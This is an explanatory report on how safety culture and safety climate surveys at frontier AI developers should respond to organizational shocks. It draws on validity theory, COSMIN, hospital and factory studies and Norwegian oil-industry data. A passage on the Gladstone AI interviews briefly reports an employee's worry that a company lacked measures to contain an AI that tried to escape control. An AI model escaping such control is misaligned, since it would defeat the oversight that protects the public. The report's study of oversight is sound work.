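# How safety culture measures should respond to organizational shocks at AI developers

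## Safety culture, safety climate and how they are measured at AI developers

Safety culture is the lasting values, assumptions and habits that determine how much weight an organization gives safety relative to other goals. Psychologists have studied it and the related idea of safety climate since at least 1980, mostly in industries where mistakes injure or kill people, such as mining, oil and gas, nuclear power and health care. More recently, regulators, auditors and campaigners have become interested in safety culture at companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of them have proposed measuring it with surveys, interviews or scorecards.

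An oil company can check its safety culture survey scores against its accident record, but AI developers have no record of catastrophes to use in this way. One substitute is to see how scores change around an organizational shock. A shock here is a datable event that could change how a company treats safety, such as a leadership crisis, the closure of a team or a wave of departures. If the scores move as theory predicts, that counts in the measure's favour. This check requires knowing what the scores represent and whether anyone has them.

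### Culture and climate

Safety climate is how staff currently perceive the priority of safety. *Safety Climate in Organizations* (Griffin and Curcuruto, 2016), a review of the research, uses the psychologist Dov Zohar's definition of it as "shared perceptions with regard to safety policies, procedures and practices". Because the perceptions must be shared, one engineer's opinion does not count as a climate. If half of a team believes that safety comes first and the other half believes the opposite, the team has an average score but no common climate. Groups within a company can also differ, so a company-wide figure may hide a large gap between the perceptions of a safety research team and those of a product team.

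Safety culture consists of assumptions that people act on without putting them into words, so it is hard to ask about directly. Griffin and Curcuruto treat safety climate as the surface of culture, and a climate survey as a snapshot that gives some indication of the culture underneath.

For a test that uses shocks, the most important difference between safety culture and safety climate is how quickly they change. Climate should respond to a shock, and can do so within months, while culture should remain stable. If a chief executive overrules the safety team to ship a product, for example, staff may revise their view of the company's priorities that week, while the habit of running a full set of safety tests before each release survives for years. A climate score that stayed flat after such an event would be suspect, as would a culture score that collapsed within two weeks.

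Griffin and Curcuruto note that many studies of "safety culture" use safety climate questionnaires, so a company that announces a safety culture score has most likely measured safety climate.

One theory of how safety climate forms explains why a shock should affect it. Employees get contradictory messages, because official policy puts safety first while deadlines reward speed. They work out which priority is real by watching what managers do from day to day and talking with colleagues, and these conversations gradually turn private impressions into a shared view. A dismissal or the closure of a team is unusually strong evidence of what managers prioritize, but whether the climate improves or worsens depends on how staff interpret it.

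### What a questionnaire looks like

A climate questionnaire is a list of short statements. For each one, the respondent picks a number from 1 (strongly disagree) through 3 (neither agree nor disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). At an AI developer, three of the statements might read:

| Statement | Dimension |
|---|---|
| When a safety test and a launch date conflict, the launch date moves. | Safety against speed |
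| Senior leaders act on safety warnings even when this costs the company money. | Trust in leaders |
| I can raise safety concerns without fear. | Willingness to speak up |

The wording about raising concerns comes from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology. The other two statements are illustrations.

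A dimension is one part of safety culture that gets its own score. Researchers have never agreed on a list of dimensions, and earlier reviews counted more than fifty variables in safety climate questionnaires. Some themes recur, above all managers' commitment to safety, which corresponds to trust in leaders in this report. The literature calls safety against speed "relative priority". Willingness to speak up corresponds to what researchers call "safety voice", which means that employees raise concerns and make suggestions.

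Resources for safety are the fourth dimension that matters at AI developers. The questionnaire from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats resources as a separate factor. In the sample report by HSE (2026), this factor covers equipment, training, staffing levels and time. An AI company would have to add computing power, because safety researchers need it to run experiments. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary rulebook that makers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can use to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it promise computing power to the people who manage severe risks, as well as suitable staff, money and access to information.

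It is worth scoring the four dimensions separately because a shock may affect only one of them. Closing a safety team, for example, immediately reduces resources, but it may or may not make the remaining staff more afraid to speak up. A single average over all four dimensions would not show whether it did.

A good climate item is a statement about something respondents can observe, such as whether launch dates move. "I worry about the risks of AI" expresses an attitude, and at an AI developer the answers would largely reflect what people already believed when the company hired them. Griffin and Curcuruto cite a 2006 meta-analysis of 22 studies from other industries by the psychologist Sharon Clarke, in which questionnaires about perceptions tended to predict accidents better than those that mixed in attitudes.

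Analysts then turn the answers into a score, either as a mean or as the share of people who agree (those who chose 4 or 5). This choice can determine whether they detect a change. In a hypothetical example, 100 employees respond to the statement about raising concerns. Before a shock, 20 answer 5, 50 answer 4, 20 answer 3 and 10 answer 2, which gives a mean of 3.8 and 70% agreement. Afterwards, 10 answer 5, 60 answer 4, 5 answer 3, 15 answer 2 and 10 answer 1. The mean has dropped to 3.45 and ten people now strongly disagree, up from none, but agreement is still 70%.

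### Validity without a record of accidents

Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects what it is meant to measure. A questionnaire labelled "safety climate" might actually measure general job satisfaction or loyalty to a popular chief executive.

Older industries can check their measures against an outside criterion, whether units with better scores have fewer accidents, and generally they do. A meta-analysis reported by Griffin and Curcuruto, covering 202 published studies with a combined sample of 127,266, supports safety climate as a leading indicator of safety outcomes. The criterion has weaknesses, though. Serious accidents are rare within any one organization, so researchers often count minor injuries that need medical attention but no time off work. Employees also leave many accidents unreported, and they seem to do so more where production pressure is high. Near misses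 are even harder to interpret, because a high count may indicate a dangerous site or one where people report diligently.

Frontier AI lacks even this imperfect standard for the outcome that people fear most. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that traditional high-risk industries developed their safety practices by learning from accidents, and that some harms from AI could be irreversible or global in scale, which would leave little chance to learn that way. The absence of a catastrophe so far does not show that any developer has a good safety culture. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) quotes Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, who had heard frontier researchers compare their work to Russian roulette, with players treating their survival of one pull of the trigger as a reason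 to pull it again.

Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides that they link to chatbots, and the Future of Life Institute added an indicator for major incidents in 2026. These cases are a weak criterion for safety culture because their number also depends on how many people use a product and for what. The European Code may eventually provide a better one, because its signatories report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, along with patterns in near misses that might be connected to them. But those reports go to regulators, and near misses would still be ambiguous as a measure.

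Without a criterion, researchers fall back on a nomological network. The term means a set of predicted relations between the construct and other things. For a score on willingness to speak up, the network might contain these predictions:

- Teams with higher scores raise more concerns through internal channels.
- The score rises and falls together with trust in leaders, though not in lockstep.
- It has little to do with satisfaction about pay.
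- It falls after managers punish someone for raising a concern.

One successful prediction is weak evidence that the score reflects willingness to speak up, but if most of the predictions hold, the pattern is hard to explain any other way. If a prediction fails, either the measure or the theory behind the prediction may be wrong. An accident record would help to show which, so the lack of one is a problem here too.

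Predictions about shocks are part of this network. They also require a measure to be responsive, meaning that it can detect a real change. Whether any existing measure of AI developers could be responsive depends on who supplies the information and how often.

### Asking the staff

In 2026 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that works on protections for employees in AI, ran an anonymous survey with Coventry University. Any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta could take part. The core survey took five minutes, and an optional extension took ten. The questions covered awareness of issues that people could raise, barriers to speaking up, how concerns are evaluated, and channels for disclosure. Nearly all of this falls under one dimension of safety culture, willingness to speak up.

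Respondents may skip any question, including the one about their employer. AIWI uses neither cookies nor IP tracking, stores contact details apart from the answers, and advises people on office devices to switch to a private one. Coventry's ethics board approved the survey. To keep out impostors, AIWI recruits through entry points it can verify, asks trivial questions that only insiders could answer, and removes responses that contradict themselves. It also monitors "metadata on survey completion", which seems to contradict its promise to collect no metadata, and nervous employees might well notice the discrepancy.

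AIWI does not compare or rank companies, and tells respondents so, to remove any reason to make an employer look better or worse than it is. This policy need not prevent AIWI from studying shocks, because the test compares each company with itself some months earlier. A bigger obstacle is that the question about employers is optional, which may leave too few answers that can be linked to each company. The lack of an earlier round is another. Answers about fear and barriers could plausibly change within weeks of a controversial dismissal, but a single round has no baseline. AIWI has promised a report, but none appears to be public as of early December 2026.

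Interviews can reveal more of what people think than ratings from 1 to 5, because people can explain their reasons. The best-known examples are the interviews for Gladstone AI's report to the US State Department, published in March 2024. According to Perrigo, Gladstone AI spoke with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. One person described what Gladstone AI called a "lax approach to safety", which came from a wish not to slow down work on more powerful systems. Another thought that their company had too few measures to contain an AI that tried to escape control, although the company expected such systems soon. Many had considered going public but feared that they would then lose their influence on later decisions. These remarks concern speed, leaders and speaking up.

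The interviews have serious gaps as a measure of safety culture. Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, described the project as a "clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their employers would avoid catastrophe. People with worries had more reason to come forward than people without them, so the interviews cannot show how common the worries were. The published excerpts also leave out the names of the speakers and their companies, which protects the speakers but prevents outsiders from telling whether a remark came before or after an event at a particular firm. A second round that put the same questions to a random sample of staff would be much more useful for studying organizational shocks.

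### Grading companies from outside

The Future of Life Institute's index does not require cooperation from company staff. For the Summer 2026 edition, published in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic ranked first with a C+. The index is the closest thing available to a time series because the institute publishes two editions a year and keeps most indicators the same.

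It also includes a survey answered by the companies, not their employees. Five of the nine companies responded: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. They described their whistleblowing policies, external tests and safeguards for internal use of models. In the section on whistleblowing, Google DeepMind and Z.ai chose the option "no changes since last year" and skipped the remaining questions. A company can truthfully report that its policy forbids retaliation even if its staff expect to be punished for speaking up.

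The index covers safety climate through an indicator on reporting culture, one of four in the domain of governance and accountability. As best practice, the institute asks for at least one anonymized survey in which 70% or more of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Its evidence sheet contains no such result for any of the nine companies, only public news about dismissals, lawsuits, leaks and non-disparagement agreements, which forbid former employees to criticize the company. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, the institute found nothing on the public record, which could mean that staff are content or that they are afraid to speak up.

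A shock can move the overall score only a little, because reviewers give one grade for the whole domain and the institute then averages the six domain grades. If every reviewer cut a company's governance grade by a full letter, the overall score would fall by a sixth of a point, just over half the distance between a B and a B-minus. But departures linked to safety count as evidence for the indicator on reporting culture, so a run of resignations can lower the domain grade directly, whatever the remaining staff perceive. Such a drop would confirm that the reviewers had followed the news, but it could not validate the index as a measure of culture, because the resignations were one of the inputs.

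The institute concedes that its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, a news report on the Summer edition, also describes several members of the grading panel as researchers and advocates with significant concerns about advanced AI. When comparing editions over time, a steady bias would matter less than a change of panel or indicators. The 2026 edition had one new reviewer and two new indicators.

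Ratings of safety frameworks are further removed from the staff. A safety framework is a document in which a company sets out how it will identify and control catastrophic risks. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, including some on risk culture. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. They caution that written commitments may not reflect what companies do.

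Such a rating barely reacts to events. A company could lose half of its safety researchers in a week and keep its score, because the document would be the same. The score changes when the company edits the text, which may happen for unrelated reasons. The Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the EU and the United States approached, so a rating could have risen during those months even if trust in leaders was falling. The rating can still be a sound assessment of the documents, but it cannot measure safety climate.

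### What the EU Code expects, and what companies have published

In Measure 8.3 of the European Code, signatories promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". One example it gives is that anonymous surveys show that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks (roughly, large-scale harms from the most capable models), aware of the channels for doing so, and familiar with the company's framework. Other examples include reporting channels that employees actively use and the absence of retaliation.

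Measure 8.3 is the closest thing to an official request for climate data at AI developers, but it is loose. Surveys are only one of its example indicators, so a signatory could point to other evidence. The measure doesn't specify questions, a passing score or an interval between surveys. It also leaves out the trade-off between safety and speed, which is probably the dimension that outsiders care about most. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under these obligations. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports where necessary, but the Code doesn't require them to publish survey results, so some companies may hold such data without anyone outside knowing.

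*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors receive access to confidential records and interview staff. The proposed schedule accounts for both slow and fast change. Auditors would assess governance and safety culture in depth at regular intervals and carry out extra reviews after major changes. The proposal gives new releases and serious incidents as examples of such changes, but not leadership crises or mass departures. Unless auditors add these events, they could miss a sharp fall in safety climate that reverses before the next regular assessment.

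No frontier developer is known to have published safety culture or safety climate scores from before and after a shock, and none seems to have published even one score. The Future of Life Institute looked for such surveys and had none to cite by June 2026. For now, researchers studying shocks at AI companies have to rely on survey evidence from other industries and on behavioural indicators, which are counts or records of conduct such as departures, petition signatures and reported concerns.

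## When a shift in the score supports a measure

Suppose that an AI developer closes one of its safety teams, and that three months later the average score for resources on its staff survey has dropped from 3.9 to 3.4. The drop supports the survey as a measure if five premises hold:

1. The event changed the company's safety culture or safety climate.
2. The change reached the people who answered the survey.
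3. The survey took place when the change would show.
4. The researchers had fixed the expected direction before they saw the scores.
5. Nothing else explains the movement.

By similar reasoning, a flat score can be evidence against a survey, but only if the event changed something, the respondents noticed, the survey was well timed, and enough people answered for a drop to be visible.

### Change as evidence for a test

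*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) points out that steady scores on a repeated test can support or undermine a measure, depending on the theory of what the test measures. The relevant theory here is that safety climate changes within months, while safety culture changes much more slowly.

Cronbach and Meehl considered a retest more powerful if an experimenter had intervened between the two tests than if only ordinary life events had occurred. An organizational shock falls between these two cases. Researchers don't control it, but they know when it happened and often have a theory about its effects.

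In one of their examples, a pupil's test scores rise after coaching. The rise supports the test as a measure of intellectual functioning if the pupil's schoolwork also improves, and counts against it if only the scores improve. Researchers therefore need evidence from outside the test to interpret the rise. At an AI developer, the equivalent of coaching would be an internal campaign about how much leaders welcome safety concerns. If the survey score for speaking up rose after the campaign but managers treated concerns exactly as before, the rise would reflect the campaign and count against the survey.

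The psychologist Stanley Porteus found that patients did worse on his maze test after brain surgery but no worse on conventional verbal tests. He argued that the maze was therefore the better measure of the ability to plan. This argument works only if there are independent grounds for believing that the surgery had damaged planning. It also depends on the verbal scores not having fallen, because a drop on every test might have reflected only general weakness after an operation.

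Cronbach and Meehl offer three explanations for a failed prediction: the test does not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the study tested the prediction poorly. People who have invested in a survey will be tempted to blame the theory. Cronbach and Meehl allow this but require new data to test the revised theory.

### Responsiveness and predictions about change

Medical researchers have developed this idea furthest, because they rely on questionnaires about pain or quality of life to detect whether patients get better. COSMIN is a set of standards for judging studies of such questionnaires, based on the views of 43 experts. *The COSMIN checklist for evaluating the methodological quality of studies* (Mokkink, Terwee and colleagues, 2010) treats responsiveness, the ability to "detect change over time in the construct to be measured", as a form of validity.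 Responsiveness is the validity of a change score (the difference between two scores) rather than of a single score. A survey could therefore rank ten companies correctly and still fail to detect a change within any of them.

Where there is no gold standard, COSMIN asks researchers to write down hypotheses about change scores before they collect the data, including the direction and size of each expected effect. For the closure of a safety team, the hypotheses might read:

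- The score for resources falls by at least 0.4 points.
- It falls at least twice as far as the score for willingness to speak up.
- Satisfaction with pay moves by less than 0.1 points.

A statistically significant drop in the score is not enough to support a measure. A significance test shows whether chance could easily explain the change, and its result depends on how many people answered. An effect size, the average change divided by the spread of the initial scores, shows how far the scores moved. Neither shows whether the scores should have moved that far, so the COSMIN panel rejected both as measures of responsiveness.

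The Swiss rehabilitation researcher Felix Angst disagreed. In *The new COSMIN guidelines confront traditional concepts of responsiveness* (2011), he argued that if the same patients fill in two questionnaires at the same times, any difference in how far the scores move must come from the questionnaires, and that clinicians simply want the one that detects change better. The COSMIN team replied with a hypothetical treatment that should have a moderate effect, measured by three questionnaires that give effect sizes of 0.8, 0.40 and 0.15. The one that gives 0.40 is the best, because the one that gives 0.8 exaggerates the effect, perhaps by showing change in people who have not changed. By the same logic, the safety survey whose scores fall furthest after a scandal is not necessarily the best.

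Angst's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that researchers choose how many hypotheses to test and which ones, so the share that succeed is partly arbitrary. In the study Angst criticized, six of eight hypotheses about mobility failed and the researchers concluded that responsiveness was poor, but a few easier hypotheses would have improved the result. The COSMIN team conceded that it had no rule for the number of hypotheses and described validation as a gradual accumulation of evidence. Under its current guideline, *COSMIN guideline for systematic reviews of patient-reported outcome measures version 2.0* (Mokkink, Elsman and Terwee, 2024), a measure counts as responsive if at least 75% of the results match predefined hypotheses.

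For a safety survey, the 75% matters less than how easily the predictions could fail. Almost any questionnaire would confirm that staff are less happy after mass dismissals. Cronbach and Meehl likewise gave more weight to successful predictions about very different things than to several about similar ones.

### How each premise can fail

An event can get heavy press coverage without changing how a company treats safety. In that case, a valid score should stay the same, and a drop would count against the survey. Using the drop itself as proof that the event mattered would be circular, so researchers need separate evidence, such as a smaller computing budget for safety research or a launch that went ahead over the safety team's objections. It can also be unclear which way the score should move. Closing a central safety team might weaken safety work, or it might move the same people into product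 teams where they have more influence.

A real change may not affect everyone who answers the survey. If a tenth of respondents worked closely with the closed team and each lowers their answer by a full point, the company average falls by only 0.1. A flat score would then be roughly correct for the company as a whole, and would not show that the survey was unresponsive. Researchers can test whether the change was concentrated in this way by predicting who will react most. *The effect of executive walk rounds on nurse safety climate attitudes* reports a randomized trial of visits by senior executives to hospital units. The researchers expected the safety climate to improve even among staff who took no part, but more strongly among those who did. An AI developer could compare the answers of people who worked with the closed team with those of people who only read about the closure.

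Either survey can be badly timed. A follow-up survey two days after the event may come before staff have worked out with their colleagues what it means. After nine months, the climate may have recovered, or another event may have changed it again. If rumours about the closure had circulated for weeks before the first survey, the "before" score would already include part of the drop. In all of these cases, a flat score is uninformative, and a small drop probably understates the effect.

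Predicting the direction of a shift beforehand matters because people can explain almost any result afterwards. They can attribute a fall in trust in leaders to lost faith, a rise to staff rallying round or critics leaving, and no change to a resilient culture. A survey that gets credit for all three results has not been tested. Cronbach and Meehl warn against substituting this sort of rationalization for validation. Even when researchers cannot foresee a particular event, they can write predictions for types of event, such as the departure of a safety leader, and deposit them with a third party. Without a prior prediction, a striking drop can still suggest a hypothesis to test at the next event.

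The requirement that nothing else explains the movement is the hardest to meet. A shock is a natural experiment. The University of Glasgow's *New framework for natural experiments* (2025), an announcement of guidance backed by British research funders, defines this as an event or process outside the researcher's control that divides a population into groups. Political scientists use a version in which something unexpected happens halfway through a survey. People who answered earlier then serve as the control group for people who answered later. Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández (2020), in *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*, examine the assumptions behind it. The main conditions are:

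- The event was unexpected.
- No other event at about the same time could have produced the effect.
- The people who answered before and after are comparable.
- Those who answered afterwards really were exposed to the event.

An AI developer will rarely meet all of these conditions. Leaders may close a team in the same week that they announce a reorganization, a product launch or a new share price for employees. Different people may answer each survey, which can change the average even if no individual has changed their view (a composition effect). Or the same people may apply stricter standards than before (response shift). A company-wide shock also leaves no unexposed group inside the company. Researchers can instead compare teams that were affected more or less strongly, survey another developer at the same times, or look at dimensions that the event should not affect.

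Scores also drift in ordinary times. At a Chinese hospital, 451 healthcare workers in 62 teams answered three safety climate surveys about a month apart. A statistical model sorted 85% of the teams into an improving pattern and 15% into a declining one. If a scandal had broken between two of the surveys, someone looking only at a declining team could have blamed the scandal for the decline. In a team that had been improving, a flat score after the scandal might hide real damage. Several surveys before the event, rather than a single baseline, would reveal such trends.

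A comparison group guards against the same mistake. In *Promoting Positive Nursing Practice Environments*, a randomized trial in primary care, the safety climate score rose significantly in the control group, from 3.42 to 3.57, and fell from 3.57 to 3.51 in the intervention group. Each group had just over 20 nurses, so the changes may well be due to chance. But researchers who had only the control group's scores could easily have attributed the rise to something that happened at work that month.

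### Inert measures and mood gauges

Even if researchers do all of this well, a single score is hard to interpret. It may never move because the culture is stable, or because it would not move whatever happened. If it moves after every shock, it may be tracking the safety climate or just how staff feel about the company in general.

*The Effect of Providing Staff Training and Enhanced Support to Care Homes*, an evaluation of a programme in England, shows why flat scores are hard to interpret. In interviews, staff said they felt empowered to suggest ideas and described a new culture of sharing information. Yet the average safety climate score rose by only 1.4 points, which was not statistically significant. The survey may have missed a real change, the staff interviewed may have been unusually enthusiastic, or scores may have had little room to rise, since medium-sized homes already averaged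 83.3 at the start. The evaluation cannot rule out any of these explanations.

The average score can also stay flat while staff become more divided. *Patient safety climate profiles across time* (Mascherek and Schwappach, 2017) therefore compared average scores, agreement among staff and the shape of the distribution at two Swiss hospitals in 2013 and 2015.

An example with invented numbers shows how little a single drop can prove. Researchers believe there is a 60% chance that an event lowered safety culture at a company. If it did, a valid measure falls 80% of the time. If it did not, a valid measure still falls 10% of the time because of chance. The overall probability that a valid measure falls is:

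0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52, or 52%

An inert measure falls 10% of the time by chance. A mood gauge falls 70% of the time, because most shocks upset people whether or not they affect safety.

A fall in the score is 5.2 times as likely with a valid measure as with an inert one (52% against 10%), so it is good evidence that the measure is not inert. But a fall is about 1.3 times as likely with a mood gauge as with a valid measure (70% against 52%), so it slightly favours the mood gauge. Researchers who began by giving the three possibilities equal chances and then see a fall should put the valid measure at 39%, only six percentage points more than before, the inert measure at 8% and the mood gauge at 53%.

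More certainty about the event's effect would not help much. If the researchers knew that it had lowered safety culture, a valid measure would fall 80% of the time and a mood gauge 70%, so a fall would still barely distinguish the two. A flat score would not support the measure either, since it is almost twice as likely with an inert measure as with a valid one (90% against 48%).

### The pattern across dimensions

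A second score that the event should not affect can help distinguish a valid survey from a mood gauge. Suppose the survey also asks about satisfaction with pay, and the researchers predict a fall in the resources score but not in the pay score. With a valid survey, the pay score falls only 10% of the time, by chance, so the resources score falls alone in 0.52 × 0.9, or about 47%, of cases. With an inert survey, the figure is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%. With a mood gauge, the two scores usually fall together because both reflect the same mood, so suppose the resources score falls alone only 5% of the time.

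| Type of measure | Resources fall | Resources do not fall | Resources fall but pay does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 52% | 48% | 47% |
| Inert | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Mood gauge | 70% | 30% | 5% |

If the predicted pattern appears, it favours the valid survey over the inert one by 5.2 to 1, as before, and now also over the mood gauge by about 9 to 1. Researchers who initially considered the three possibilities equally likely should now be 77% confident that the survey is valid, instead of 39%. Nearly all of this increase comes from a score that did not move, so the evidence is in the pattern across dimensions, much as Porteus relied on the verbal tests that his patients could still do.

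The benefit depends on choosing the second score well. Trust in leaders would be a poor choice after the closure of a safety team, because it could fall for safety-related reasons. So would satisfaction with pay if the company had frozen salaries in the same month. An event that upsets staff but is unrelated to safety, such as the loss of a popular perk, is also a useful test. A valid safety score should barely change after it, while a score that merely tracks mood should drop.

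A hospital study, *Impact of random safety analyses on structure, process and outcome indicators*, found a pattern of this kind. After staff began to carry out random safety checks, positive answers about safety climate rose from 58.3% to 69.8%. Answers about relations with colleagues, working conditions and stress showed no significant change, though a general improvement in mood would probably have raised those too. But the number of respondents fell from 67 to 48, so some of the rise may reflect a change in who answered.

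### A factory experiment

The best evidence that climate scores can respond to a known cause comes from a randomized field study at a company that makes sections for large metal structures. In *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, Zohar and Polachek (2014) randomly assigned 13 of 26 team supervisors to receive feedback and the other 13 to receive none, although they had to swap one team because its supervisor was about to retire.

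The intervention lasted 12 weeks. Students phoned seven to nine workers from each team at random times and asked about their last conversation with their supervisor. The workers rated how important safety, speed and teamwork had seemed to the supervisor. Supervisors in the experimental group then saw their ratings as a bar chart in a private session of 30 to 45 minutes, and set themselves goals. The process was repeated once, six weeks later. Workers filled in a safety climate questionnaire six to eight weeks before the intervention and again six to eight weeks after it. 86% took part.

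| Average score | Feedback: before | Feedback: after | No feedback: before | No feedback: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety climate (1 to 5) | 3.32 | 3.93 | 3.19 | 3.29 |
| Workload (1 to 5) | 2.75 | 2.37 | 2.73 | 2.64 |
| Teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.92 | 3.44 | 2.67 | 2.71 |
| Safety behaviour, as workers reported it (1 to 5) | 2.81 | 3.20 | 2.75 | 2.93 |
| Safety audit (1 to 10) | 6.01 | 7.79 | 6.23 | 6.09 |

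Safety climate rose by 0.61 points in the teams whose supervisors received feedback and by 0.10 in the others. The difference is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for two short meetings per supervisor. Accounting for the two groups' different trends explained an extra 15% of the variation in scores for safety climate, 18% for teamwork, 12% for workload and 8% for safety behaviour.

The design addresses most of the five premises. The phone interviews checked whether supervisors had changed and whether workers had noticed. Ratings for safety messages rose from 1.84 to 2.78 on a three-point scale, and ratings for speed fell from 2.27 to 1.41. Zohar and Polachek predicted the direction of each effect. Random assignment and the control group make other causes unlikely, and the two outside auditors did not know which teams had received the intervention.

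The safety climate score might still reflect workers' mood, since happier workers might give better ratings for safety climate, teamwork and workload. But better moods would not easily explain the audit results, because outsiders inspected matters such as fire and electrical risks. Another score, for how closely supervisors watched for mistakes, barely changed (2.78 to 2.81). This also suggests that better moods did not lift ratings generally, although Zohar and Polachek had included that score as a control variable and made no prediction about it.

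The result transfers only partly to shocks at AI developers. The questionnaire asked about direct supervisors, whose behaviour the intervention changed, so it was unusually likely to register an effect. A crisis among senior leaders may leave direct supervisors' behaviour unchanged. The study tested an improvement, and scores may respond differently to damage. It also doesn't show how long the effect lasted, because the company changed hands and Zohar and Polachek cancelled the survey they had planned for a year later.

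Self-reported safety behaviour also improved in the control group, and Zohar and Polachek suspect that the phone interviews themselves were part of the reason. Repeated safety surveys at an AI developer could likewise make staff think more about safety.

### Changes in scores and changes in behaviour

If safety climate scores respond to real changes, one might expect behaviour to change with them. *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* (Cooper and Phillips, 2004) compared the two at a packaging plant with 540 staff. The plant was introducing a programme in which trained employees watched their colleagues for 10 to 20 minutes a day and recorded the percentage of listed behaviours performed safely. Staff answered a safety climate survey at the start and again 12 months later.

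Six of the seven climate scales improved significantly. At each survey, departments with better scores on the main group of scales also tended to behave more safely, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.90. Changes in climate and behaviour were less closely related, with a correlation of 0.56 across six departments, which was not statistically significant. In the coating department, climate scores rose slightly while safe behaviour fell from 69% to 52%. In the finishing department, behaviour improved about twice as much as climate, measured by effect size.

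The survey separated safer departments from less safe ones better than it tracked changes within each department over time, which matches COSMIN's distinction between single scores and change scores. But Cooper and Phillips had too little data to show that changes in climate and behaviour are unrelated. With only six departments, a correlation must exceed about 0.8 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a fairly strong relationship. The response rate also fell from 69% to 35%, and the study had no control group.

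The record of behaviour was also flawed, because employees regularly replaced checklist items that everyone had performed safely for ten weeks. This could lower the percentage even if nobody behaved less safely, so some of the mismatch may come from the checklist rather than the survey. A count of safety concerns at an AI developer could mislead in the same way if the company opened a new reporting channel between two surveys.

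## Staff cuts in the Norwegian oil industry, 2007 to 2019

Offshore oil workers in Norway have answered much the same safety survey every two years since 2001, so their scores cover the years before, during and after a deep round of staff cuts. *The differential impact of organizational restructuring and downsizing* (Mathisen, Tjora and colleagues, 2023) describes how the oil price fell from about $100 a barrel in September 2014 to $30 in January 2016. By the end of 2014, companies had begun to cut staff, merge teams and departments, and pay less attention to maintenance. Government estimates of the job losses range from more than 10% to nearly 25%.

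The national regulator, Petroleum Safety Authority Norway (now Havtil), runs the survey as part of a larger project on risk. According to Havtil (2026), the project began in 1999 because the industry was unsure how major structural changes had affected safety. Mathisen and colleagues analysed seven rounds of the survey, from 2007 to 2019, with 62,535 responses from offshore facilities and onshore plants.

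### How the survey recorded cuts and safety climate

Downsizing means reducing headcount, and restructuring means rearranging teams, tasks or reporting lines. Respondents reported, yes or no, whether their workplace had seen workforce reductions or redundancies in the past year. They also reported whether they had experienced reorganizations that affected how they planned or carried out their own work. Mathisen and colleagues counted any reorganization, even if the respondent said it had no significant consequences. The 2019 questionnaire didn't include the "no significant consequences" option, so that year's restructuring group is not quite comparable with those of earlier years.

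The safety climate index averages responses to nine statements, each scored so that 5 is the best answer. *Feltstudie* (Aalberg, Bye and colleagues, 2019), an interview study for the regulator, reproduces average scores from offshore facilities for seven of the statements, which appear below.

| Statement (shortened) | 2013 | 2015 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In practice, production comes before health, safety and the environment | 3.69 | 3.55 | 3.30 |
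| Deficient maintenance has made safety worse | 3.18 | 3.05 | 2.72 |
| Simultaneous operations often create danger | 3.82 | 3.84 | 3.66 |
| Accident reports are often "embellished" | 3.49 | 3.42 | 3.13 |
| I ask colleagues to stop unsafe work | 4.62 | 4.61 | 4.59 |
| I report dangerous situations | 4.74 | 4.73 | 4.69 |
| Safety is my first priority at work | 4.72 | 4.71 | 4.67 |

The remaining two statements are about whether managers take safety delegates seriously and whether safe equipment is easy to get.

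Between 2015 and 2017, the first four scores fell by an average of 0.26 points and the last three by only 0.03. Workers may have behaved as safely as before or been reluctant to criticize themselves. Either way, an index that averages both kinds of statement understates how much their view of the workplace changed.

### The gap in 2017

The table shows average safety climate scores for the four groups in five of the seven rounds. The last two columns are calculated from the group averages and sizes that Mathisen and colleagues report.

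| Year | Neither | Downsizing only | Restructuring only | Both | All responses | Share with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 4.03 | 4.01 | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.98 | 13% |
| 2013 | 4.18 | 4.00 | 4.04 | 3.92 | 4.07 | 17% |
| 2015 | 4.21 | 4.10 | 4.07 | 3.96 | 4.03 | 60% |
| 2017 | 4.18 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.73 | 3.88 | 55% |
| 2019 | 4.18 | 4.04 | 4.01 | 3.76 | 4.01 | 23% |

In 2017, staff who had been through both downsizing and restructuring scored 0.45 points lower than staff who had been through neither, a gap of about two thirds of a standard deviation. Those who had been through only downsizing scored 0.18 points lower, as did those who had been through only restructuring. Two years later, the gap for staff who had been through both was still 0.41 points (calculated from unrounded scores).

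The combined gap in 2017 is larger than the sum of the two separate gaps (0.36), which Mathisen and colleagues take as a sign that each change makes the other worse. But a yes-or-no question doesn't measure how deep the cuts were, and workplaces that had both changes may simply have lost more people.

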